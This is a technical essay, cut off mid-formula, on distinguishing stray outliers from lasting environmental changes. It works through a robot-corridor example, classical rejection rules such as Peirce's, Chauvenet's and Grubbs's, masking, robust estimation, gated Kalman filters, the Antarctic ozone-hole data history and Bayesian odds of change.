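# Outlier or Novelty: Telling a Stray Observation from a Changed Environment

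## Two explanations of a surprising observation

An observation that differs sharply from past experience may be a stray event in an otherwise unchanged environment, or it may be the first sign that the environment has changed. Statisticians usually call the stray event an "outlier", and researchers who build robots and software agents have recently settled on "novelty" for the change. The two call for opposite reactions but can look exactly alike at first.

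A delivery robot crosses the same corridor about a hundred times a day. Its crossing times have followed a normal distribution with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 5. One morning a crossing takes 85 seconds, which fits two different explanations. Someone may have stood in the way for a while and then walked off. Or workers may have resurfaced the floor overnight, in which case the wheels slip on the new surface and every crossing from now on will be slow.

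### The terms, on this example

The bell curve around 60 seconds is the robot's *reference distribution*, the probability distribution that an agent or analyst assumes normal observations come from. Statisticians use the term in the same way, and *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) starts from a reference distribution or, failing that, a dataset sampled from it. The dataset is the more realistic starting point, because the robot actually has a log of past crossings, from which the 60 and the 5 are estimated. A reference distribution can also depend on circumstances. The paper's example is the number of bicycles out on hire, which an analyst has to judge against the time of day. Similarly, if the corridor fills with people every noon, 85 seconds may be ordinary at a quarter past twelve but very surprising at three in the morning.

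*Surprise* is how improbable an observation is under the reference distribution, whatever caused it. The slow crossing lies five standard deviations above the mean. Under the bell curve, a crossing at least that slow happens about once in 3.5 million crossings, or once in 95 years at a hundred crossings a day. Bad luck on an ordinary crossing is therefore a poor explanation, provided that the bell curve is accurate that far from the mean, which can't be determined from a log of a few thousand crossings.

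An *outlier* is an isolated observation, very improbable under the reference distribution, in an environment that has not changed. If a passer-by blocked the robot once, the 85 seconds are an outlier. A *novelty* is a lasting change in the environment that the agent did not expect and that makes its reference distribution wrong. If the new floor caused the delay, the floor is the novelty and the 85 seconds are the first sign of it.

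A *changepoint* is the moment at which the distribution producing the observations changes. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, define changepoints as abrupt variations in the parameters that generate a sequence of data. One of their examples is similar to the corridor case: a robot must navigate using past sensor data, although someone may since have closed a door or moved the furniture. In the corridor, the changepoint occurs at night, when the workers lay the new surface. The robot makes its first slow crossing hours later, and can only draw a conclusion about the floor after that. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that an agent may not encounter a novelty immediately, and that the change may become apparent only after several actions.

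Surprise and novelty can each occur without the other. The passer-by causes a very surprising observation but is not a novelty. A new floor that raises the mean crossing time from 60 to 62 seconds is a novelty, but a 62-second crossing is unsurprising, since about one in three crossings of the old floor took longer.

Whether a change counts as a novelty also depends on the agent. If the building's manager had entered the resurfacing and the expected delay in the robot's map, the same floor would not have been a novelty to that robot. The floor makes no difference to a second robot that never uses the corridor.

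### Opposite responses

If someone blocked the way, the robot should discard the 85-second crossing and keep its model. The old mean and standard deviation will describe tomorrow's crossings as well as they described yesterday's, and the 85 seconds carry no information about them. If the floor is new, the robot should use the 85-second crossing to revise its model, because that crossing is the only evidence about the new surface. The thousands of crossings in the log were all made on the old floor.

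*NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) presents a simulated grid world for testing how agents respond to change. It distinguishes outlier methods, which assume a correct or expected distribution in advance and treat whatever falls outside it as aberrant, from novelties, which change the distribution itself. Grubbs' test, for example, is a common way to find a single outlier and assumes approximately normal data (NIST, *Grubbs' Test for Outliers*). *NovelCraft* (Feeney, Schneider and colleagues, 2022), a dataset recorded by an agent in a modified version of Minecraft, distinguishes the two by what should happen next. Detecting a novelty suggests that the agent's model needs revision, whereas an outlier is a rare event that the existing model already predicts will happen occasionally. The corridor example fits this description of an outlier only loosely, because a bell curve that gives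 85 seconds a one in 3.5 million chance barely allows for pedestrians. A designer who wants the model to cover them has to add them.

Both wrong responses waste time, but they differ in whether the robot can discover its mistake. Suppose a detour always takes 70 seconds. If the floor has worsened, raising the mean crossing time to 85 seconds, and the robot keeps its estimate of 60, it loses an average of 15 seconds a trip, but each crossing gives it new evidence that the estimate is wrong. If the floor hasn't changed and the robot raises its estimate to 85, it takes the detour and loses an average of only 10 seconds a trip. But it no longer crosses the corridor, so it makes no observations that could correct the estimate. Balloch and colleagues describe a similar trap in their grid world, where a door that used to need a key becomes unlocked. An agent that doesn't explore after the change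 may keep fetching the key indefinitely.

Simple averaging keeps the estimate close to the old model, even though it looks like a compromise. If the log holds a thousand crossings, adding the 85-second crossing moves the mean from 60 to about 60.025 seconds. That is harmless if a pedestrian caused the delay. But if a new floor has raised the true mean to 85, the average would take 4,000 slow crossings, or forty days, to reach even 80.

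### How other authors use the words

This vocabulary is not standard. Pruzhinskaya, Ishida and colleagues (2026) report in *SNAD*, an account of their team's searches for unusual objects in sky surveys, that astronomers have no agreed definitions of "anomalies", "novelties" or "outliers" and often treat the words as synonyms. They call anything the detection algorithm scores highly an outlier, and keep "anomaly" for objects or phenomena of scientific interest. Many outliers are not anomalies in this sense. In one of the team's searches, 68 percent were spurious light curves (records of an object's brightness over time). Neither word implies that anything has changed, since a rare kind of supernova is an anomaly in their sense even though the sky behaves as it always has.

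The most familiar definitions in software are probably those in *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, part of the guide to scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. They differ in the training data. "Outlier detection" is for data that already contain outliers, and the algorithm tries to fit the regions where the data are densest and ignore the rest. "Novelty detection" tests whether a new observation belongs with clean training data, and an outlier in this setting "is also called a novelty". An engineer who searches last year's crossing times for old blockages is thus doing outlier detection. If the engineer first cleans the log and then tests this morning's crossing against it, that is novelty detection. The 85 seconds then count as a novelty whether a pedestrian or a new floor caused them, so the label doesn't imply that the environment has changed.

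Much of statistics follows the same usage. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* describes the goal of novelty detection as finding observations that deviate significantly from the expected pattern, and its examples of novelties include fraud and disease outbreaks. A fraudulent payment can be a single bad record among good ones, while an outbreak changes the process that produces the records, at least for a time. "Outlier" can be just as broad. A review of statistical outlier methods in the trade publication PharmTech notes that a shift in a manufacturing process's mean or variability can create an outlier, so an apparently stray measurement may mean the process has changed.

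*AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022), a proposal for agents that learn on their own initiative after deployment, draws a different distinction, between the known and the unknown. An outlier is novel if it is of an unknown kind. A chief executive's salary is an outlier because it is far from the other employees' salaries, but it is not novel because everybody knows about such salaries. The paper's running example is a hotel robot that greets guests by name. A guest it has never seen is novel until it has asked his name and taken some pictures. Yet the hotel has not changed, since new guests arrive every day. The paper also sets aside the various kinds of data shift because other researchers have covered them at length. This seems to exclude the resurfaced corridor, where the numbers change but no new kind of object appears.

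Researchers who study agents in changing environments use "novelty" only for changes that last. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe novelties as permanent shifts, not one-off errors in sensing or in the transition from one state to the next. In an early statement of the research programme, *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) calls for agents that can respond to "sudden, long-term changes in their environments". He imagines an underwater vehicle, built for one stretch of coast, that strays into waters where unfamiliar kelp fouls its propellers and strong currents drag it off course.

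These researchers do not fully agree on what counts as novelty, and one open point is whether a change has to do damage. Langley's problem concerns changes that degrade performance, and so does the definition of the field in *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025). In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study language-model agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. For them, a novelty leaves the task as it was but invalidates an assumption behind a strategy that would otherwise have succeeded. Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, count any alteration to a game's rules or scoring, such as letting a straight beat a flush in poker, and then measure how much it disturbs each player's results. Balloch's dissertation, *Efficient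 Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2024), which grew out of the grid-world project, also counts helpful changes, such as "shortcut" novelties that make the best route to the goal shorter. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) opens by asking, among other things, whether even a random sensing error in an unchanged world is novel.

### The usage adopted here

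From here on, "novelty" has the agent researchers' meaning in its wider form: a lasting, unexpected change that makes the reference distribution wrong, whether or not it does harm. A floor that cut the crossing time to 45 seconds would qualify. The scikit-learn sense covers both the pedestrian and the new floor, so it cannot distinguish dropping a data point from revising a model. Liu and colleagues' sense depends on whether the agent has met this kind of thing before. That is a useful but separate question, because a robot may have met slippery floors elsewhere and still have the wrong distribution for this corridor.

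A drawback of this choice is that nobody can confidently call the 85 seconds an "outlier" or a "novelty" on the morning they occur, because the right word depends on the state of the corridor, which a single crossing time does not reveal. "Surprise" is the neutral word for what the robot can calculate at that point. Results from the statistical literature need translating into these terms, because a detector in the scikit-learn sense has measured only surprise when it reports a novelty.

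"Lasting" is also a matter of degree. A pallet left in the corridor for three days and then removed affects about three hundred crossings, far too many for a stray event. Langley assumes that changes are reasonably stable and requires the agent to update faster than the environment changes. This suggests a workable test: a change is lasting enough if the agent can learn it and still have time to use what it has learned. The pallet is then a novelty for a robot that adjusts within ten crossings, but only a run of bad readings for one that needs a month of data.

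Two other cases fit the corridor's two explanations less neatly. One is gradual drift, a lasting change that doesn't happen at any single moment, as when the wheels wear down and the mean crossing time rises by a tenth of a second a week. The other is a broken instrument, which can give persistently wrong readings in an unchanged world, as when a faulty clock adds 25 seconds to every crossing. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* uses the term "faux novelty" for observations that look new although the world hasn't changed.

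## Rejecting outliers and what every rule takes for granted

Benjamin Peirce, an American mathematician, published a formal rule for deleting bad readings in 1852, and clerks at the United States Coast Survey used it for decades. Later rules use different cutoffs, but all of them compare a suspect reading with a majority that the analyst assumes is good. This works well when a pedestrian in the corridor caused the suspect reading, but if the floor has changed, it can keep an agent wrong for years.

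### Peirce and Chauvenet

Peirce's criterion compares two explanations of N readings. Either all of them are good and follow one normal distribution, or n of them are abnormal and only the rest follow it. The analyst calculates the probability of the errors with the suspects kept and with the suspects deleted, then multiplies the second figure by the probability of making exactly n abnormal observations. If the product is still larger than the first figure, the analyst deletes the suspects. Without the extra factor the analyst would delete far too many readings, because removing the most extreme one always reduces the spread of the rest. The formula in effect sets the contamination rate ε, the share of observations that are outliers, at n/N. For one suspect in ten readings the factor is 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.039. For two it is 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 0.0067.

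Ross (2003), in *Peirce's criterion for the elimination of suspect experimental data*, reduces this to a table and a short procedure. The analyst computes the mean and standard deviation of the whole set, looks up the cut-off for one doubtful reading, and deletes any reading further from the mean than that. If any are deleted, the analyst repeats the test with the lower cut-off for one more doubtful reading, keeping the original mean and standard deviation. Ross's example has ten pressure readings with a mean of 98.6 kilopascals and a standard deviation of 5.02. Two of them, 89.0 and 90.0, look low. The cut-off for one doubtful reading is 1.878 standard deviations, or 9.43, so the analyst deletes 89.0 (9.60 from the mean) and keeps 90.0 (8.60 from the mean). The cut-off for two is 1.570 standard deviations, or 7.88, so the analyst then deletes 90.0 as well. The remaining eight readings have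 a standard deviation of 1.66.

William Chauvenet's rule of 1863 is simpler. It deletes a reading if a normal sample of that size would contain, on average, less than half a reading at least that far from the mean. Weisstein, in *Chauvenet's Criterion*, writes the condition as N × Pr(|Z| ≥ z) < 1/2, where z is the distance from the sample mean in sample standard deviations and Z is a standard normal variable. For a day's 100 corridor crossings, the tail probability must be below 0.005, so the cut-off is about 2.81 standard deviations. The rule keeps crossings between 46 and 74 seconds and deletes the 85-second crossing, which is five deviations out. Strictly, the sample should include the slow crossing, which raises the standard deviation to about 5.6 and reduces the crossing's score to about 4.4, still above the cut-off.

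The one-half is a convention, and Ross objects to it as arbitrary. Even if 60 and 5 are exactly right, the rule rejects an average of half a good crossing on a day without outliers, and it rejects at least one on about 39 percent of such days. On Ross's pressure readings, however, Chauvenet's rule is more lenient than Peirce's criterion, and its cut-off of 1.96 standard deviations keeps all ten. Chauvenet thought Peirce's criterion was more general, and offered his own rule partly to give readers confidence in Peirce's.

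Both rules assume that good readings have normally distributed errors, as does the Q-test. *Detection of outliers in measurements* (Bruno and Svoronos, 2012) names the Q-test and Chauvenet's criterion as the methods analysts use most. A busy corridor would probably violate this assumption because pedestrians produce a long tail of slow crossings, and Chauvenet's rule would then delete genuine crossings more often than the 39 percent figure suggests. Peirce's criterion also assumes that abnormal readings are few. Chauvenet's rule, in its usual form, deals with one abnormal reading at a time.

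### Grubbs's test and the highest possible score

Chauvenet's rule puts a standard deviation estimated from the sample into a formula meant for one known exactly. Most rejection rules had this fault in 1936, according to Pearson and Chandra Sekar (1936), in *The Efficiency of Statistical Tools and A Criterion for the Rejection*, and it made their stated risk of deleting a good reading inaccurate. Grubbs's test corrects it. The statistic G is the largest deviation from the sample mean, divided by the sample standard deviation. NIST gives the two-sided cut-off as

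G > ((N − 1)/√N) × √(t² / (N − 2 + t²)),

where t comes from Student's t distribution with N − 2 degrees of freedom at a significance level of α/(2N). Dividing α by N allows for the fact that the analyst has picked out the most extreme of N readings.

Such scores can behave oddly in small samples, as NIST's worked example shows. Seven mass-spectrometer readings lie between 199.31 and 202.18, and the eighth is 245.57. Measured against the other seven, the eighth is about 37 standard deviations from their mean. Yet its G is only 2.47, because the standard deviation used to calculate G includes the eighth reading and is inflated by it. The test still rejects the reading, because the cut-off for a single high reading among eight is 2.03. A rule that deletes only readings more than three standard deviations from the mean of all eight would have kept it.

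No reading in a sample of eight could have failed that three-deviation rule. Take n readings of which n − 1 are identical and one lies a distance d away. The mean moves d/n towards the odd reading, which leaves that reading d(n − 1)/n from the mean. The squared deviations add up to d²(n − 1)/n, so the sample variance is d²/n and the standard deviation is d/√n. Dividing gives a score of

(n − 1)/√n,

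and d has cancelled out. Any scatter among the other readings only lowers the score, so this is the maximum. (Pearson and Chandra Sekar's paper proves the limit in the form √(n − 1), because it divides by n rather than n − 1 when computing the variance.) For ten readings the maximum is 2.85 and for eleven it is 3.02. A three-deviation rule that uses the sample's own standard deviation can therefore reject nothing in a sample of ten or fewer. A new robot could make nine crossings of a minute each and then one of an hour, and the rule would pass all ten.

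Grubbs's cut-off is the same factor, (N − 1)/√N, multiplied by a number smaller than one, so it always lies below the highest possible score and the test can work with few readings. Suppose the new robot's first ten crossings are nine ordinary ones, with a mean of 60 seconds and a standard deviation of 5, and one of 85 seconds. The slow crossing scores 2.44, above the 5 percent cut-off of about 2.18 for a single high value. This test also assumes approximately normal data, and its alternative hypothesis is that the sample contains *exactly one* outlier.

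### Masking

The words "exactly one" matter because Grubbs's test can miss outliers when there are two. If two of the new robot's ten crossings, rather than one, take 85 seconds, the mean rises to 65 and the standard deviation to 11.4. Each slow crossing then scores only 1.75, and the test detects no outlier. Statisticians call this masking, because outliers inflate the mean and standard deviation and so make one another harder to detect. The test would miss the two crossings even if both took an hour, since two equal outliers among ten readings can score at most 1.90 each.

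Pearson and Chandra Sekar discovered the effect in a closely related test by William Thompson. They made up five small samples with outliers anyone would see, and Thompson's test found an outlier in only one. At the significance level they used, the test cannot reject more than one reading until the sample reaches 11, more than two until it reaches 22, or more than three until it reaches 32, whatever the data. They compared the statistician to a carpenter who is called to an unknown job and can bring only one tool.

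Later tests reduce masking by looking for several outliers together. NIST's *Generalized ESD Test for Outliers* describes one that needs only an upper limit on their number. MathWorld's *Peirce's Criterion* presents Peirce's rule as somewhat resistant to masking too, because it sets its threshold jointly for several suspects. That resistance depends on how the analyst applies the rule. With two 85-second crossings out of ten, the joint cut-off of 1.570 would remove both. But Ross's procedure starts with the cut-off for one doubtful reading, 1.878. Neither crossing exceeds it, so the procedure stops before reaching the joint cut-off.

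Because of masking, whether Chauvenet's rule deletes a robot's slow crossings can depend on how many there are rather than on whether the floor has changed. Suppose a day's 100 crossings include several of exactly 85 seconds, and the rest average 60 with a standard deviation of 5. If there are seven slow crossings, each scores about 2.9 and the rule deletes them all, but if there are eight, each scores about 2.76 and the rule keeps them. The rule also ignores when the slow crossings happened. Eight scattered through the day suggest eight pedestrians, while eight in a row at the end suggest that something happened in the afternoon. The rule keeps them in both cases, because the mean and standard deviation don't depend on the order of the crossings.

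Ross's pressure readings raise the same issue. The low values came second and seventh, which is consistent with an occasional glitch. If they had come ninth and tenth, an engineer would have wondered whether the pressure had dropped, but Peirce's criterion would still have rejected them.

Pearson and Chandra Sekar were unusually explicit about the assumption behind this. Anyone who rejects outlying observations is presumably assuming that "the majority of observations come from some single normal population" and that one or two do not. They added that a tool works only under certain conditions, and that checking those conditions generally takes a different tool. Their example was the lead-line, a weighted cord that sailors use to measure depth at intervals. It is reliable where the sea bed changes gradually but dangerous where there may be pinnacles of rock, because no amount of sounding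 between the pinnacles will reveal them. A rejection rule can likewise test whether a crossing belongs with the majority, but the analyst has to know already whether the majority still describes the corridor.

### Do robust methods escape the assumption?

A statistician could reply that the trouble lies in the bell curve and in the fragile mean, and that robust methods have dealt with both. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed to model imperfect data as

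(1 − ε)F + εH.

An observation comes from F, the distribution of good data, with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from H, a contaminating distribution about which the analyst assumes very little. The analyst chooses an estimate that outliers can't move far, instead of finding and deleting them.

Huber's own estimator limits how far any one reading can move the estimate. Readings near the estimate count in full, and any reading beyond a chosen distance counts as though it lay at that distance. If the limit is 1.5 standard deviations, the 85-second crossing affects the estimate like one of 67.5 seconds. Adding it to a log of a thousand crossings moves the estimate by less than a hundredth of a second. A crossing of an hour would move the estimate no further, but it would move the ordinary mean by 3.5 seconds. Huber proved that, when F is normal and the contamination symmetric, an estimator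 of this kind has the smallest worst-case variance in large samples, so his result still depends on the shape of F. The median does not rely on that shape, and it also tolerates the largest possible share of bad data.

So the objection is partly right. To use these methods, the analyst doesn't need to know where the good data are centred, how the bad data arise, or (for the median) that anything is normally distributed. The methods also avoid the all-or-nothing decision. NIST recommends them when there is no reason to think the odd reading is an error, and advises against deleting such a reading without careful thought.

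They do need most of the data to be good. Suppose all the outliers are crossings of 85 seconds or more. If they make up 10 percent of the data, the median is 0.7 seconds too high. The error is 4.8 seconds at 40 percent and 10.3 at 49 percent, and from 50 percent the outliers can put the median anywhere. A better formula wouldn't remove this limit. If half the crossings in a log cluster around 60 seconds and half around 85, the data fit a 60-second corridor with 50 percent contamination and an 85-second corridor with 50 percent contamination equally well. An analyst who picks 60 "because that is what the corridor takes" is relying on an earlier belief about the corridor rather than on the data.

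Software for more complicated data relies on similar assumptions. The scikit-learn guide describes an "elliptic envelope", which fits an ellipse around the central mass of the data. The fit is robust to outliers, but it commonly assumes that regular data are Gaussian. In the guide's comparison, it gets worse as the regular data split into two clusters and fails completely when they are strongly non-Gaussian. The alternative in that comparison, a one-class support vector machine, handles several clusters by learning a flexible boundary. But the guide classes it as a novelty detector, so someone must already have decided which data are regular.

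In a changing environment, "majority" also needs a time span. After the floor worsens, the median of a thousand-crossing log stays on the old side until the robot has made a thousand slow crossings, about ten days' worth. The median of the last eleven crossings changes sides after six. That is far quicker, but six crossings behind a slow-moving cleaning machine would have the same effect. Robust estimation thus leaves the question of this report to whoever chooses the window. (Robust change detectors, which look at the order of the readings as well, belong with the methods for telling a lasting change from a run of outliers.)

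### The gate that confirms itself

A robot that underestimates the corridor's crossing time keeps using the corridor, so it should eventually learn the true time. A rejection rule can prevent this. Suppose the robot's designer adds a gate that treats any crossing more than three standard deviations from 60 seconds (outside 45 to 75) as an error and leaves it out of the average. On the old floor the gate is harmless, because it rejects only about one good crossing in 370, or roughly one every four days.

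Then workers resurface the floor, and the mean crossing time changes permanently to 85 seconds, with the standard deviation still 5. The upper limit of 75 is now two standard deviations below the true mean, so the gate passes only 2.3 percent of the readings and rejects the rest, even though they are correct. The readings that pass come from the fastest crossings and average 73 seconds instead of 85. If the robot keeps a running average that began with a thousand old crossings, that average rises only to 60.8 after a month and three thousand crossings. It takes nearly four years to reach 70 and can never pass 73.

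The failure confirms itself because the program uses its estimate to choose which readings can correct that estimate. An engineer who inspects the cleaned log after a month finds that every crossing took between 45 and 75 seconds and that the average is close to 60, as the model predicts. The evidence against the model is in the discarded readings, which average about 85 seconds, and in their number, which has risen from one every four days to 98 a day. But many programs keep neither the discarded readings nor the count.

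A fixed gate also does the most damage when the change is largest. If the new floor had raised the mean only to 70 seconds, the gate would have rejected 16 percent of crossings, and the average of the accepted ones would have settled at 68.6 seconds, which is tolerable. A robot that looks only at accepted crossings has more trouble detecting a large change than a small one, even though the large change is more obvious in the raw data.

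The same thing happens in Kalman filters, which engineers use to track a position or another changing quantity from noisy measurements. At each step the filter predicts the next measurement and compares the prediction with the actual measurement. The difference, called the innovation, has predicted variance S = P + V, where P is the variance of the filter's estimate and V is the variance of the measurement noise. The filter then moves its estimate by a fraction P/S of the innovation. To protect it from wild readings, designers often add a gate that skips the update when the innovation exceeds, say, 3√S. In several dimensions the gate uses the corresponding squared distance.

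Whether a gated filter can recover depends on Q, the amount by which P grows at every step to allow for drift in the true value. While the gate is rejecting readings, nothing reduces P, so the gate gradually widens. Suppose V = 25 for the corridor and every crossing of the new floor takes exactly 85 seconds. The gate accepts a crossing when S reaches about 69. If the designer allowed for a drift with a standard deviation of one second per crossing (Q = 1), this happens on the fortieth slow crossing, and the estimate jumps from 60 to 76. With an allowance of a tenth of a second (Q = 0.01), it takes about 4,400 crossings, or forty-four days. If the designer assumed that the corridor never changes and set Q to zero, the gate never widens and rejects every slow crossing.

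The standard filter's uncertainty, P, depends on the settings and on which updates took place, but not on the size of the rejected innovations. The gate therefore widens at the same pace whether the predictions keep missing by 25 seconds or by 250.

### The Antarctic ozone hole

The best-known story about rejected data concerns the ozone layer. In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They had found with a ground instrument at Halley Bay that spring ozone over Antarctica had fallen considerably, although the circulation of the lower stratosphere seemed unchanged, and they suggested chlorine chemistry as the cause. By 1984 the ozone layer above the station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of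 the ozone hole*. Existing models had predicted only small changes for at least another decade.

A steady decline over several years persuaded the team, who saw it when they plotted the lowest eleven-day average of each spring. A single low spring would have been much weaker evidence, because spring values vary with the weather. Halley had also surprised people before. In an account reproduced by the British Antarctic Survey, Gordon Dobson, who designed the instrument, describes the first readings in 1956, which were about 150 units below what he and his colleagues expected for September and October. They had based that expectation on Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, shifted by six months, but Halley has a different annual cycle. The readings looked low because the reference distribution was wrong from the start, not because the atmosphere had changed.

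The software that processed ozone data from NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite never discarded any, according to Richard McPeters, who headed NASA's ozone processing team. It flagged values below 180 Dobson units as possibly wrong, since nobody had reliably measured anything so low before 1983. Nimbus-7 had been mapping ozone since 1978 but did not report the Antarctic ozone hole first, and the usual explanation is that its software threw the low values away. Pukelsheim (1990), in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, had heard a version that blamed robust statistics in particular, and found a similar one in a German newspaper. No colleague could give him any facts, so he wrote to NASA and received McPeters's account. McPeters traced the myth to a colleague's mistaken answer in a television interview.

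The software did assume that the atmosphere was as it had been in the past, at a deeper level than the flag. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, explain that the satellite measures ultraviolet radiation, from which the algorithm had to infer the amount of ozone. The algorithm used 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, covering totals from 200 to 650 units, and could not produce a reliable number far outside this range. Bhartia and McPeters describe a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica for September and October 1983. Low values therefore did drop out of the normal product, but they were not lost, as the popular story claims.

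According to NASA, the claim that nobody noticed is also wrong. Processing ran about nine months late, and the team reached the October 1983 data in the summer of 1984 (accounts differ between June, July and August). A sudden increase in the number of flags caught their attention. They suspected the instrument, which was well past its design life, but ruled that out. Then they checked against the ground station at the South Pole, which had reported a normal 300 units where the satellite showed less than 180. The station's readings were wrong because its observers had used the wrong wavelengths, but it didn't withdraw them until 1986. New South Pole data in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted an abstract for a conference the following August, and the British paper came out before the conference took place.

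Joseph Farman's account is less kind to NASA. In an oral history interview, which a reader quotes below Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), he says that the software was flagging something like 70 percent of the October data and "no-one was looking at it". But he also says that NASA knew by about January 1985 and had at least not deleted the values. The December 1984 abstract supports NASA's main claim, that its team had recognised the low values as real before the British paper appeared. The evidence for what happened in the months before that is mostly the team's own recollection.

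Schmidt, a climate scientist who had often told the popular version himself, blames poor communication more than trust in algorithms. In October 1983 Jonathan Shanklin, one of the three British authors, wrote to a NASA centre to ask whether satellites could confirm values of around 200 units at Halley. The letter went to people who worked with balloons and rockets, and there is no record that it reached the satellite team. In 1984 Shigeru Chubachi reported low values from the Japanese station at Syowa, but his report got little notice.

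NASA's team could recover because it had kept the rejected readings and a count of them, both of which the corridor robot's gate discards. Lifting the flag would not have been enough, because the algorithm had no profile for an ozone layer that thin. The team made new profiles by extrapolating from those for 200 and 250 units. The shape of these new profiles later proved to be wrong at lower altitudes, but the maps made with them were close to those the team drew years afterwards with measured profiles.

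## Discard one surprising observation or learn from it

A rejection rule compares the 85-second crossing only with the old description of the corridor. With Bayes' rule, the robot can compare several explanations of the crossing, including one in which the floor has changed. It gives each explanation a prior probability, multiplies that by the probability of the crossing under that explanation, and compares the products. Peirce's criterion works in roughly the same way, but both of its explanations assume an unchanged corridor.

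### One crossing and then another

Suppose that one crossing in 100 is an outlier (ε = 0.01) and that the corridor changes once in 1,000 crossings on average (h = 0.001). At a hundred crossings a day, that makes one outlier a day and one change every ten days. An outlier can take any time from 0 to 200 seconds with equal probability. A change moves the mean to a new value, also anywhere from 0 to 200 with equal probability, and later crossings scatter around the new mean with the old standard deviation of 5. (No robot crosses a corridor in zero seconds, but even spreads keep the arithmetic simple.)

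For a surprising crossing time x, Bayes' rule then gives, very nearly,

odds of change to outlier = (h/ε) × p(x | change) / p(x | outlier),

where p is a probability density, here the probability per second of crossing time. The prior odds h/ε are 1 to 10. If the crossing was an outlier, the density at 85 seconds is 1/200. If the corridor has just changed, the new mean might be 80 or 85 or 93, and averaging over all the possible means gives 1/200 again. Both explanations predict the reading equally well, so the odds stay at 1 to 10.

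The 85-second reading nearly rules out a third explanation, an ordinary crossing on the old floor. The probabilities are now about 90 percent for an outlier, 9 percent for a change and 0.5 percent for an ordinary crossing. (An ordinary crossing remains the most probable explanation for times of up to about 79 seconds.) But a crossing longer than 85 seconds wouldn't help the robot choose between an outlier and a change, because even 150 seconds would leave the odds of change to outlier at 1 to 10.

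The next crossing is far more informative. Suppose it takes 84 seconds. If the first slow crossing was an outlier and the floor is unchanged, the second is most likely another outlier. That has a density of 0.01 × 1/200, or 0.00005, and the chance of an ordinary crossing this slow adds less than 2 percent to it. If the corridor has changed, the new mean is about 85 seconds, give or take 5, based on the first crossing. The second crossing should then fall around 85 with a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1, which gives a density of 0.055 at 84 seconds. This is about 1,100 times the density for an unchanged floor, so the odds in favor of a change rise from 1:10 to about 110:1.

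If the second crossing takes 61 seconds instead, it fits an unchanged corridor very well, with a density of about 0.077. If the corridor has changed, the density is only about 0.00023. Most of that small density comes from the possibility that the new mean is in the low seventies, about 12 seconds from both crossings. The rest comes from the possibility that the 61 is itself an outlier on the new floor. The odds that the first crossing was an outlier become about 3,400 to 1.

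| Second crossing | Odds of change to outlier for the first |
|---|---|
| 61 seconds | 1 to 3,400 |
| 74 seconds | about even |
| 84 seconds | 110 to 1 |
| 140 seconds | 1 to 10 |

The 140-second crossing in the last row is even more surprising than one of 84 seconds, but it resembles neither the old mean nor the first slow crossing, so it doesn't help show whether the 85 was a stray observation or a sign of change. The evidence for a change comes from the agreement between the two slow crossings. *Methamphetamine-induced adaptation of learning rate dynamics depend on baseline performance* notes the same point from research on learning, where changes in the underlying state make successive outcomes more correlated and noise makes them less so.

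Longer sequences have more combinations to compare. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) describes a method that calculates a joint probability for each pair of a possible time since the last change and a possible position of the latest outlier. For each pair, it excludes the supposed outlier and calculates how well the remaining observations fit together.

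### What the odds depend on

The calculation assumes that both rates are known, and the contamination rate affects the result in two ways. If pedestrians delay one crossing in ten rather than one in a hundred, the prior odds of a change fall to 1 to 100, and a second outlier becomes ten times as likely. The 84-second crossing then leaves the odds about even, instead of 110 to 1 in favor of a change. The robot can estimate ε reasonably well from a month of its log, which contains about thirty outliers, but its estimate of h will be poor because the month contains only about three changes.

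The result also depends on outliers occurring independently. Suppose a slow cleaning machine causes most delays, and half the time it delays the next crossing by about as much. Two similar slow crossings are then about twice as probable if the corridor has changed as if it hasn't, so the odds of a change rise only to 1 to 5. A robot designed on the assumption of independence would relearn the corridor whenever the machine delayed two crossings in a row by similar amounts.

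The odds of a change also depend on how widely outliers and new means are spread. The first crossing left them unchanged only because the two spreads were the same. If the designer knows that no new floor will move the mean by more than 10 seconds, a single crossing of 85 seconds lowers the odds of a change to about 1 in 740. If outliers can instead last up to an hour, while new means still lie between 0 and 200 seconds, the same crossing makes a change the more probable explanation, at 1.8 to 1, because spreading outliers over an hour gives very little probability to any particular second.

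A designer can't avoid the issue by choosing a very wide spread for everything, either. If outliers and new means are both spread evenly over twelve hours, the most probable explanation of the 85 seconds is an ordinary crossing of the old floor, at about 54 percent, even though such a crossing happens only once in 3.5 million. Statisticians call this the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix-variate Models* (2025) proves a related result for Bayes factors, the ratios by which data change the odds between two hypotheses. It shows that whether an observation counts as an outlier can depend on one parameter of the test, sometimes very sensitively.

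The calculation is still useful. In the original example, a second crossing multiplies or divides the odds by several hundred, which is enough to override a prior that is wrong by a factor of ten. It is harder to correct a list of explanations that omits the true one. If the robot's clock were faulty, for example, persistently slow readings would convince the robot that the corridor had changed, because its list didn't include a broken clock.

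### From odds to learning rates

Many programs keep a single running estimate instead of a list of hypotheses. The learning rate is the usual measure of how far the estimate moves after each observation, as a fraction of the prediction error. At a rate of 0 the program discards the new observation, and at a rate of 1 it discards all the earlier ones.

When there are no rare events, the best rate is the relative uncertainty,

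τ = σ_μ² / (σ_μ² + σ_N²),

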